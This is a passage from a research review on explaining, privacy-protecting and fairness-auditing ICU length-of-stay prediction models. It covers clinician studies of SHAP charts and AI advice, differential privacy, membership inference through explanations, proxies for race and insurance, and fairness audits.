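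With only 14 patients, the differences in plausibility and overlap could be due to chance. The scores were automated, and no clinicians took part. The language model was also very small, and a stronger one would probably write better explanations. But the language model was not given the SHAP values or XGBoost's internals, so it could only write a medical justification for XGBoost's prediction. Given the same inputs, a stronger model would make that justification more convincing, but no more faithful to how XGBoost reached the prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues suggest using attributions to check such narratives.

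Another approach uses the same language model to make the prediction and write the reasons for it. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) began by testing this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to predict in-hospital deaths in MIMIC-III. After a model had argued for an outcome, it assigned that outcome almost 100% confidence. One large model's confidence in its answer was at least 99.98% for every one of 3,228 patients, which makes its output useless for ranking them by risk. Its reasoning usually stated a conclusion just before the answer and tended to mention only evidence on one side.

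They therefore trained a model to write separate cases for survival and death, then give its answer without writing a verdict first. The probability it assigns to that answer is the risk score. On MIMIC-III, the model reached an AUROC of 0.867, slightly above the 0.855 of the best specialised network in the comparison, and its probabilities were much better calibrated than those of other language-model methods.

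Clinicians rated the two-sided reasons 0.62 points more helpful than one-sided ones, but no more or less correct. Presenting both sides may resemble how doctors think about patients who are improving in some ways and getting worse in others.

Jang and colleagues also tested faithfulness, on another set of ICU patients. They erased the measurements listed in the model's explanation for its predicted outcome, and its predictions changed far more than when they erased the same number of values at random. When the model generated new explanations after such deletions, the points that depended on erased measurements mostly disappeared. This is better evidence than plausibility alone because it shows that the predictions depend on the measurements in the text, though not that the model weighed them as the text describes.

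For comparison, an attribution method was applied to a conventional neural network. In one patient who survived, the attributions marked full consciousness as unfavourable and low bicarbonate, which can mean that the blood is too acidic, as favourable. In a patient who died, they marked a very high white cell count and high urea as favourable. Clinicians would reject all four interpretations. The attributions may still describe the network correctly, since it may have learned an odd association or used one measurement to correct for another. The two cases therefore don't show whether the mismatch with medical knowledge comes from the network or the attribution method.

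## Whether explanations improve clinicians' acceptance and decisions

A clinician can find an explanation sensible and still make the same decision they would have made without it. Research on explainable models often fails to distinguish four outcomes: whether clinicians like an explanation, understand it, rely on the model more because of it, and make better decisions with it. Hospitals need better decisions, but many surveys measure only whether clinicians like the explanations.

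Clinicians can like an explanation they don't fully understand. Cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their experience, but one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most called the charts intuitive after a short introduction, but that doesn't show they read the charts correctly. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations in a scheduling tool, and nurses who looked more often were more satisfied. The researchers didn't check whether the nurses understood the explanations, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them.

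### Three charts and 206 clinicians

A study published in January 2026 measured preference and understanding. It used MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would need intubation (a breathing tube) within the next hour, rather than length of stay. The researchers used ten measurements, chosen by clinicians, from the previous six hours for 4,608 patients. A random forest had the highest AUROC of the models they tried, 0.94, and they explained its predictions with SHAP.

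ICU staff look for trends, but ordinary SHAP plots show a single moment, so the researchers designed three charts that include time. They then surveyed clinicians online, using seven multiple-choice questions to test comprehension and rating scales to measure usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. After quality checks, 206 responses remained.

| Chart | Share who preferred it | Comprehension score |
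|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of measurements and their contributions | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot, with features pushing the risk up or down | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart of importance over time | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians liked the heatmap best and rated it easiest to use, but they understood it least. Their ease-of-use ratings were therefore a poor guide to how well they read a chart. The researchers suggest that clinicians liked seeing the raw measurements and the model's contributions together. Clinicians might also have read the heatmap better with more time than a short survey allows. This matters for length of stay because staff can study a forecast at a morning meeting for longer than they can study an intubation warning.

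The survey didn't measure reliance or clinical decisions, such as whether to intubate a patient. It also had no comparison group that saw the prediction without a chart, so it can help a designer choose between charts but can't show that any of them is better than showing no chart.

Other studies have compared written explanations with other kinds. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed clinicians about predictions made from ICU notes. The clinicians preferred reasons written by a language model to highlighted words or examples of similar patients. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested advice on ordering blood products before surgery with 63 surgeons and physicians. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation, though greater acceptance is an improvement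 only if the advice is good.

### When following the model is the right choice

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the invented example below, a model predicts whether each of 100 patients will stay more than seven days and is right about 80.

| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 patients) | 60 without explanations, 72 with | 20 without, 8 with |
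| Model wrong (20 patients) | 10 without explanations, 14 with | 10 without, 6 with |

With explanations, clinicians accept the model's predictions for 86 patients, up from 70. Appropriate reliance, which counts correct predictions accepted plus wrong ones rejected, rises from 70 (60 + 10) to 78 (72 + 6). But the clinicians catch only 6 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10. Appropriate reliance rises because they agree more often with a model that is usually right, not because they have become better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

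If clinicians behaved the same way in a hospital where the model was right about only 40 patients in 100, appropriate reliance would fall from 60 in 100 without explanations to 54 with them. An explanation that helps in one hospital could therefore do harm in another, even if clinicians respond to it in the same way.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in an experiment on AI advice based on several types of data. Adding explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

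### Biased models and chest X-rays

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in JAMA that measured decisions directly. They gave written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

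Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

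Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps (points) | Change in accuracy with heatmaps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. On average, most of the loss remained, even when the heatmap contained the clue that something was wrong. The margin is wide, though, so heatmaps might still recover much of the loss. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnie, reports that two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be biased by patient demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

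The finding that wrong predictions make clinicians less accurate probably applies to length of stay too, perhaps more strongly. The clinicians in that study could diagnose most cases correctly without help, whereas physicians who predict length of stay at admission are right only a little over half the time, even when they predict only a broad range. Physicians whose own estimates are unreliable have less reason to reject a wrong prediction.

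The heatmaps' failure is harder to apply to length-of-stay models. Such a model would list "age over 80: +3 days" instead of highlighting a patient's bones, so a clinician would see at once that age was driving the prediction. But older patients often do stay longer, so an exaggerated effect of age might look reasonable. Mistakes also cause different harm, because a wrong diagnosis can lead directly to wrong treatment, while a wrong length-of-stay forecast more often leaves a bed empty or postpones an operation.

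Other work on images also suggests that explanations add little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

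Experience may change how explanations affect people's decisions, but the evidence conflicts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, on predicting whether patients needed hospital care, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones followed it more. Only ten clinicians took part, and the cases the model got wrong also seemed harder for people, so their agreement with it could reflect difficult cases as much as misplaced trust.

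### Intensive-care doctors and advice on drug doses

The experiments closest to length-of-stay prediction in setting, though not in task, concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 ICU doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no help and others with what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose and a list of the most important features.

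Seeing only the AI's suggested dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what unaided doctors chose for the same patients. When the AI also listed features to explain the dose, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely, and several doctors commented that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the advice improved prescribing.

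*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested how 38 physicians responded to clearly bad advice in a simulated ICU with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. A screen showed invented AI recommendations with four kinds of explanation. Each physician saw six recommendations, two of which were unsafe because they gave extreme doses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts requests for a senior opinion.) They stopped about 63 of 76 unsafe recommendations and let through about 108 of 152 safe ones, so about three quarters of their responses were appropriate in the terms of the two-by-two table.

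Physicians handled bad advice much better here than in the X-ray experiment, but the explanations may not be the reason, because every physician saw them and there was no comparison group. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed usable data from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times against 704, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. The explanation that physicians rated least useful, a set of similar cases from the training data, drew the most attention of the four relative to its size on the screen.

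The physicians probably recognised the unsafe doses because they were extreme. Length-of-stay errors are rarely so obvious. For example, a forecast of nine days wouldn't look wrong for a patient who will leave after four.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in late 2025, that compared three ways of presenting the advice. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases from MIMIC-IV and randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. They withheld the advice for one case. Five experts had already scored every possible treatment.

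| What physicians saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better than no advice. Showing a single recommendation did work better than showing options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often moved towards it without adopting it, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the other drug. These nearby treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

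The experiment compared formats and did not test explanations against no explanation, but it shows a weakness in the two-by-two table. The table has no category for a doctor who expects a four-day stay, sees a forecast of nine days and plans for six, because that doctor has neither followed the model nor overridden it. Studies of length of stay could record each doctor's estimate before and after the forecast and check which was closer to the actual stay.

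### What doctors, nurses and bed managers need explained

Most experiments test doctors making decisions about one patient. A physician might use a length-of-stay forecast to talk to the family or to start arranging rehabilitation. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on earlier interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which variables drove a prediction, what had changed in the patient's condition, and how certain the model was. They regarded certainty as part of the explanation, though a SHAP chart doesn't normally include it. But *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, includes two studies whose participants wanted to understand the output but not the model.

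A charge nurse, who runs a shift and assigns nurses to patients, mainly needs to know which patients are likely to leave in the next day and what is delaying them. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with critical care staff in Australia. One nurse thought a prediction about moving a patient to another bed might need less explanation than help with diagnosing pneumonia. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. For a charge nurse, "no ward bed yet" would be a more useful reason than a list of blood results, but models trained only on clinical measurements can't identify that reason.

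A bed manager needs to know how many beds are likely to become free. Suppose 16 patients each have a 25% chance of leaving tomorrow. The expected number of free beds is 16 × 0.25 = 4, and if the departures are independent, the standard deviation is √(16 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.7. The manager should therefore plan for about two to six free beds. A SHAP chart explaining each patient's prediction wouldn't narrow that range. The manager would gain more from knowing whether a quarter of such patients actually leave, and whether a full ward tends to delay many discharges together, which would widen the range.

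### Tools in hospitals

Searches of the published research found no length-of-stay model trained on MIMIC-III that a hospital has deployed or tested prospectively. INFORMS's press release *New Study Reveals AI's Transformative Impact on ICU Care* (2025) says that an explainable length-of-stay model went through "real-world testing with ICU clinicians". The release appears to describe the published version of the graph study. If so, the testing was the survey of six physicians, who didn't use the model to manage patients.

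Santos and colleagues prospectively compared physicians' forecasts with those of commercial software in São Paulo, but they tested accuracy, not whether using the forecasts improves care.

The best-documented tool in daily use comes from Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool's XGBoost models, which the network trained on its own records and runs every morning in seven hospitals. The models predict whether each patient will leave within 24 or 48 hours, among other outcomes. A green alert marks likely discharges, and clicking on a prediction opens a SHAP chart. By April 2023, more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers used the tool.

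At all seven hospitals, the models were better than the discharge dates doctors had entered at ranking patients by how soon they would leave. Doctors and models also made different mistakes. At the largest hospital, half of the patients whom doctors expected to leave within 48 hours did so, compared with 72% of those who also had a green alert from the model.

To estimate the effect on length of stay, Na and colleagues compared 15 general medical and cardiology units that had fully adopted the tool by early 2023 with 12 that had not.

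| Average hospital stay, mid-January to mid-April (days) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| Units that had not fully adopted it | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

Stays in the comparison units rose by 0.89 days over two years. If stays in the adopting units had risen as much, they would have reached 5.65 days, so the researchers credit the tool with saving 0.67 days per patient. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Stays in the adopting units didn't fall below their 2021 level. The units weren't randomly assigned to use the tool, and they weren't ICUs. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) probably describes the same tool. In it, Daniel Kombert, a Hartford executive and co-author of the 2023 paper, says that less experienced doctors may be more cautious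 about sending patients home.

Shorter stays are an improvement only if patients are ready to leave. In data from before the tool went live, patients discharged with a green alert were less likely to return within 30 days than those discharged without one. This suggests that the alerts identify patients who are safe to send home, but it doesn't show what happened to readmissions once staff began acting on the alerts.

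The SHAP charts changed some doctors' thinking. The models gave a lot of weight to variation in the size of red blood cells when predicting death, which the doctors hadn't usually considered. After looking at the literature, they agreed to include it in their assessments. But the study can't separate the effect of the charts from the effects of the predictions, alerts, staff training and extra attention to discharge that came with them. Because staff open the charts with a click, a hospital could test their effect by switching them off in randomly chosen units, leaving the predictions on, and comparing lengths of stay and readmissions.

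## What removing sensitive attributes does for privacy, fairness and explanations

A hospital that shows staff the reasons for a length-of-stay forecast has to decide whether those reasons may include race, religion or insurance. Developers often delete such sensitive attributes before training, to make patients harder to identify or to stop the forecast from depending on a patient's race or insurer. Deletion protects privacy a little and fairness less than it seems to, and it can make an explanation harder to check.

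### How MIT de-identified the records

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lists 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. Johnson and colleagues' 2016 paper on MIMIC-III describes how the MIT laboratory removed them. The laboratory shifted dates into the years 2100 to 2200 but preserved the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season.

The law also treats exact ages above 89 as identifying, because so few people live that long. The laboratory changed these patients' birth dates so that they appear to be over 300 years old. If a developer misses this, a model's explanation can exaggerate the effect of age. In a linear model that adds 0.02 days per year of age, a recorded age of 300 would add 4.7 days to the predicted stay compared with an average patient of 65, while a true age of 91 would add about half a day.

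MIMIC-III still records sex, ethnicity, religion, language, marital status and insurance. Suppose someone knows that a neighbour was in one of these ICUs and looks for her among the 38,597 adults in the data. Her sex and age might narrow the search to about 250 people, and a diagnosis shared by one patient in 50 would reduce that to about five. If only one of the five has her religion, that identifies her. If religion is removed from the data, five candidates remain, but the searcher may also know that she spent 11 days in intensive care. The shifted dates preserve the exact length of each stay, and probably only one of the five stayed that long.

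*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) cites research that re-identified anonymised health records by linking them with public data. It notes that patients often don't mind doctors or researchers seeing their records. The greater concern is that companies could buy health data and link it to what they already know about their customers.

Deleting religion from the database would make such searches somewhat harder. The database stays the same if religion is removed only from a model's inputs, so that removal can only limit what someone learns from the model.

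### What a model and its explanations can leak

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. A model that has partly memorised its training data tends to make more confident predictions for those patients than for new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. Membership can itself be sensitive. Anyone who learned that a person was among the 119 patients in the lung cancer study would know that the person had lung cancer.

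*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive analysis of how explanations add to the risk that an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. When a model's prediction for a patient is very certain, attributions based on tiny changes to each feature are all close to zero. They tend to vary more for patients the model was not trained on, so an attacker can guess membership from their spread. Using the full list of attributions works slightly better than using the spread alone, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks.

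The same review reports that leakage from attribution methods varies with the number of inputs, the number of possible outcomes and overfitting. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also identifies overfitting as a main cause. Methods such as LIME leak comparatively little, because the altered records they use lie outside the training data. Explanations that display influential training cases breach privacy directly.

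A simple model doesn't always protect privacy better than a black box. *SoK* describes a readable model that was trained to imitate a black box and was more vulnerable to membership inference than the original. This result may not hold for scorecards or rule lists that weren't trained as imitations.

Explanations may also reveal a patient's attributes. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites attacks that infer race and gender from explanations, and others that reconstruct a model's private inputs from Shapley values. Deleting race from the inputs may not stop someone from inferring it, because the attributions for its proxies can carry much of the same information.

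### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from a trained model, whatever else they know. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set E of models that training might produce,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, one patient's data can raise a probability by at most about 11% if ε is 0.1. The limit is a 33-fold increase if ε is 3.5, and almost 3,000-fold if ε is 8.

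The usual method works on each patient's gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error for that patient. It first shortens any gradient above a set limit, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. With a limit of 1, clipping cuts a gradient of length 4 to a quarter of its size. Unusual patients tend to have long gradients, so clipping shortens gradients most for the patients whom the model predicts worst.

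Suriyakumar and colleagues measured the loss in predictive performance on 21,877 first ICU stays in MIMIC-III. They used data from the first 24 hours to predict which patients would stay more than 3 days and which would die in the ICU, and averaged AUROC over successive years of data.

| Task | Model | No privacy | Weak privacy | Strong privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay over 3 days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
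| | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Death in the ICU | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Strong privacy (an ε of about 3) removed almost half of logistic regression's advantage over chance in predicting length of stay. The weak setting had an ε above 150,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, although the researchers note that such training may resist real attacks better than this figure implies. Predictions of death degraded more because clipping and noise hide rare patterns first, and deaths are rare, whereas about half the patients stayed longer than 3 days.

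Black patients made up about 8% of the cohort. For length of stay, AUROC for Black and white patients differed by less than 0.01 at every privacy level. Similar AUROCs can still hide differences in the yes-or-no predictions. Without privacy, the share of long stays that the neural network caught was 5.4 percentage points higher for white patients than for Black patients, and with strong privacy the gap was 5.3 points. The network also raised more false alarms for white patients. These gaps varied so much from year to year that they may be due to chance, and there is no sign that privacy widened them. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because the private models had become poor for everyone.

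They did find a difference in which patients' data helped most, though they tested this only for predictions of death. They estimated how much each training patient's record helped or harmed the predictions for other patients. Black training patients were the most helpful group for predicting Black patients' outcomes when the model was trained without privacy protection, but white patients were the most helpful under strong protection. The estimates varied between patients by several times their average, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

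Later studies found larger harms and possible ways to reduce them. In *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) trained language models to assign diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III notes, a different task from predicting length of stay. Adding privacy protection lowered the F1 score by more than 40% and widened the recall gap between men and women by over 3%.

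In *SoftAdaClip*, Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025) tried to reduce such gaps by changing how clipping works. One of their three tasks was predicting length of stay from MIMIC-III notes, with an ε of 8. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 1 cuts gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 to 1. Their smooth version cuts them to 0.79 and 0.82, which preserves some of the difference, and the limit adapts during training. The method reduced gaps between groups in loss (the error that training minimises) by up to 87% compared with ordinary private training, but that was the best result across three datasets, only one of which concerned length of stay.

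Smoothing can't be the whole reason. Under the same formula, gradients of length 20 and 1,000 both end up within a thousandth of the limit, so very unusual patients still have gradients of nearly the same length. In the researchers' tests, smoothing with a fixed limit didn't consistently narrow the gaps, and neither did an adaptive limit without smoothing. They also summed the loss over patients instead of averaging it, so some of the gap may reflect group size unless they compared equal numbers from each group.

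*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, notes that most studies report fairness at only one privacy level. A hospital that wants a particular level of privacy therefore has little evidence on how much it would disadvantage smaller groups of patients.

### Why deletion leaves proxies

Medicare, a US public insurance programme, covers most people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. If a developer deletes age but keeps insurance, a model can still roughly estimate most patients' ages.

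Suppose an ICU has 1,000 patients, half of them 65 or over. Medicare covers 450 of the older patients and 50 of the younger ones. Older patients stay 5 days on average and younger ones 3, and insurance makes no difference within either age group. If age is deleted, the model can at best predict the average stay of everyone with the same insurance.

| Patient | Number | True average stay (days) | Prediction with age | Prediction without age |
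|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, Medicare | 450 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 65 or over, other insurance | 50 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Under 65, Medicare | 50 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Under 65, other insurance | 450 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |

For 900 patients, the prediction changes by only 0.2 days, so the model still depends heavily on age. For the other 100, it is now wrong by 1.8 days. Deletion therefore does the most harm to patients whose insurance is unusual for their age, such as younger people with disabilities.

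Race also has proxies. An older formula estimated kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by about 1.2 for Black patients, a practice that Suriyakumar and colleagues mention as disputed. A model that has those three inputs and the final result can infer almost perfectly whether a patient was recorded as Black.

A small loss of accuracy after deleting an attribute, like the one Zi and colleagues found when they left out ethnicity, doesn't show that the information is gone. Ethnicity may have added little to begin with, or other features may have replaced it.

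The predicted outcome can also be a problem. Cornelis and colleagues describe an algorithm that used healthcare costs to measure need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were and cut their access to extra care by more than half. Length of stay has a similar weakness. If patients with one kind of insurance wait longer for a rehabilitation place, the training data will include those delays, and a model that predicts their stays accurately may lead a hospital to plan for the delay instead of removing it.

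### Equal errors, calibration and counterfactuals

Whether a model is fair depends on what fairness requires. One definition is equal error rates, which researchers call equalized odds. Among patients who do stay long, the model should miss the same share in every group. Among those who don't, it should raise the same share of false alarms. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group *a*,

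where Y is the actual outcome, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the sensitive attribute.

Calibration by group requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each group, not just overall.

A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. In the invented example below, a model gives every patient either a 60% or a 10% chance of a long stay, and both figures exactly match the actual rates in both groups.

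| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given 60% | 60, of whom 36 stay long | 20, of whom 12 stay long |
| Patients given 10% | 40, of whom 4 stay long | 80, of whom 8 stay long |
| Long stays caught | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False alarms among short stays | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

If staff prepare for a long stay whenever the predicted probability is above one half, they will miss 40% of the long stays in group B and 10% in group A, because long stays are twice as common in group A. Which definition of fairness matters more depends on the use. A bed manager who adds up the probabilities needs them to be calibrated, while a patient who needs an early rehabilitation booking is worse off if the model misses long stays in their group more often.

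Counterfactual fairness requires that an individual patient would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Changing only the race field is not enough to test this, because a model that does not use the field would always pass. A patient who had lived as a member of another group might also have had different illnesses, doctors and test results, any of which could change the prediction.

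Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, combine this idea with equal error rates. Their proposed version requires the same prediction only if the patient's actual outcome would also have been the same. They reject another common rule, that a model should predict long stays equally often in every group, because even a perfect model would break it if long stays were more common in one group.

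### Simulating the same patient with another race

Pfohl and colleagues tested their definition on 129,633 Stanford patients, predicting at the end of the admission day who would stay in hospital for at least seven days. These were whole hospital stays, not ICU stays. About 24% of Black patients and 20% of white patients stayed that long.

The researchers trained a neural network to simulate each patient as a member of another racial group, because no database contains the same patient with two different races. The network learned a summary of each patient that was meant to be independent of race, then generated the record and outcome the patient might have had in the other group. The researchers then trained predictors with a penalty for giving the real and simulated patients different risks when their outcomes matched.

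Without the penalty, turning Black patients into members of any other group lowered the average predicted risk of a long stay, and turning other patients into Black patients raised it. According to the paper, these predictors had no race input, so the difference must have come through other features. The difference is more direct evidence that other features act as proxies for race than a small change in accuracy is. The penalty removed nearly all of it.

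The AUROC was 0.851 for an ordinary model that included race and between 0.843 and 0.845 for the penalised models. At one typical setting, the AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.823 for Black patients and from 0.847 to 0.838 for white patients. The test set had only about 520 Black patients, so the larger fall for them may be due to chance. The AUROC for predicting death fell more, from 0.893 to 0.800 under the strongest penalties.

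The method's weakness is that nobody can check the simulated patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a different simulator could fit the data equally well, and that a model that is fair under their simulator may be unfair in reality.

### Error rates by race and insurance

*Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) audited an XGBoost model that predicted which ICU stays would last at least four days. The model used vital signs, laboratory results and drugs from the first 24 hours, but not race, gender or insurance. Overall, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and correctly identified 62% of long stays.

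| Group | Long stays audited | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 271 | 55% |
| Medicaid | 35 | 69% |
| Other insurance | 249 | 58% |
| White | 370 | 57% |
| Black | 60 | 57% |
| Hispanic | 17 | 47% |
| Asian | 13 | 54% |

The model missed 45% of long stays among Medicare patients and 31% among patients with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Leaving insurance out didn't equalise the error rates in this sample, which included only 35 long Medicaid stays. The true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 30 percentage points. Most Medicare patients are older, so any real gap might reflect a difference between age groups.

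Kakadiaris reports consistent disparities by race, but the numbers don't support this. The model caught the same share of long stays for Black and white patients. When Kakadiaris filled in missing values with means, it caught 48% for Black patients and 55% for white patients. With medians, it caught 58% and 53%, so the gap changed direction. Each Black patient with a long stay counts for 1.7 percentage points, so a handful of changed predictions is enough to produce such swings.

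The breakdown covers only 1,832 of the 9,156 test stays, and the model identified about 57% of the long stays among them, so this subset wasn't typical of the whole test set. Some patients may also have had stays in both the training and test data.

### Attempts to correct the gaps in Wales

*Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (2025) also tries to correct the differences. The study covers 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 Welsh patients and predicts which will last at least four days. The researchers trained separate random forests for men and women, with AUROCs of about 0.76. They excluded ethnicity from the inputs but kept it for the audit.

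Among men, the model missed between 19.5% of long stays in the Asian group and 33.3% in the group labelled "Other". Among women, the miss rate varied by about 12 percentage points across groups. Some of these groups were tiny, with Black women making up 0.15% of women's admissions and women in the "Other" group 0.19%. The model missed 11.1% of long stays among women in the "Other" group, which probably means one stay out of nine.

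The researchers first tried separately adjusting each ethnic group's threshold for predicting a long stay. The table shows how this changed the gap between the groups with the best and worst results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of long stays and the share of short stays that the model classifies correctly.

| Measure | Change in gap, men (points) | Change in gap, women (points) |
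|---|---|---|
| Long stays missed | +1.7 | −3.6 |
| False alarms | −7.4 | +9.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | −1.8 | +5.6 |

Narrowing one gap widened another. The second correction retrained the model with more weight on patients who contributed to the unfairness. It cut the men's gap in missed long stays by 9 points but didn't narrow the other gaps for either sex. It aimed for a gap of at most 20 points, which the uncorrected models already met on the test data. The paper concludes that neither method fully achieved equal performance.

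The two corrections also affect privacy differently. With separate thresholds, the hospital must know each patient's ethnicity when it makes the prediction, while reweighting requires that information only during training.

### Training with and without age and race

None of these audits examined whether removing sensitive attributes changes the explanations. Cornelis and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-III with two pairs of neural networks. The networks in each pair differed only in whether they received the patient's race (white or non-white) and age group (18 to 45, or over 45). One pair predicted length of stay as a number, and the other predicted whether it would exceed three days. They trained the networks on 70% of the data and tested them on the remaining 13,337 patients.

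They ranked features with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks. They then applied the faithfulness tests described earlier, keeping only the top half of the features to measure sufficiency and deleting that half to measure comprehensiveness. In the two tables below, a positive number means that the group did better with age and race included than without them. The first table covers the yes-or-no task.

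| Group | Patients | Fewer wrong predictions | Better comprehensiveness | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63% | −2.26% | +0.53% |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44% | +4.89% | +2.44% |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26% | −0.23% | +0.29% |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16% | +5.60% | +0.72% |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26% | −0.77% | +0.65% |

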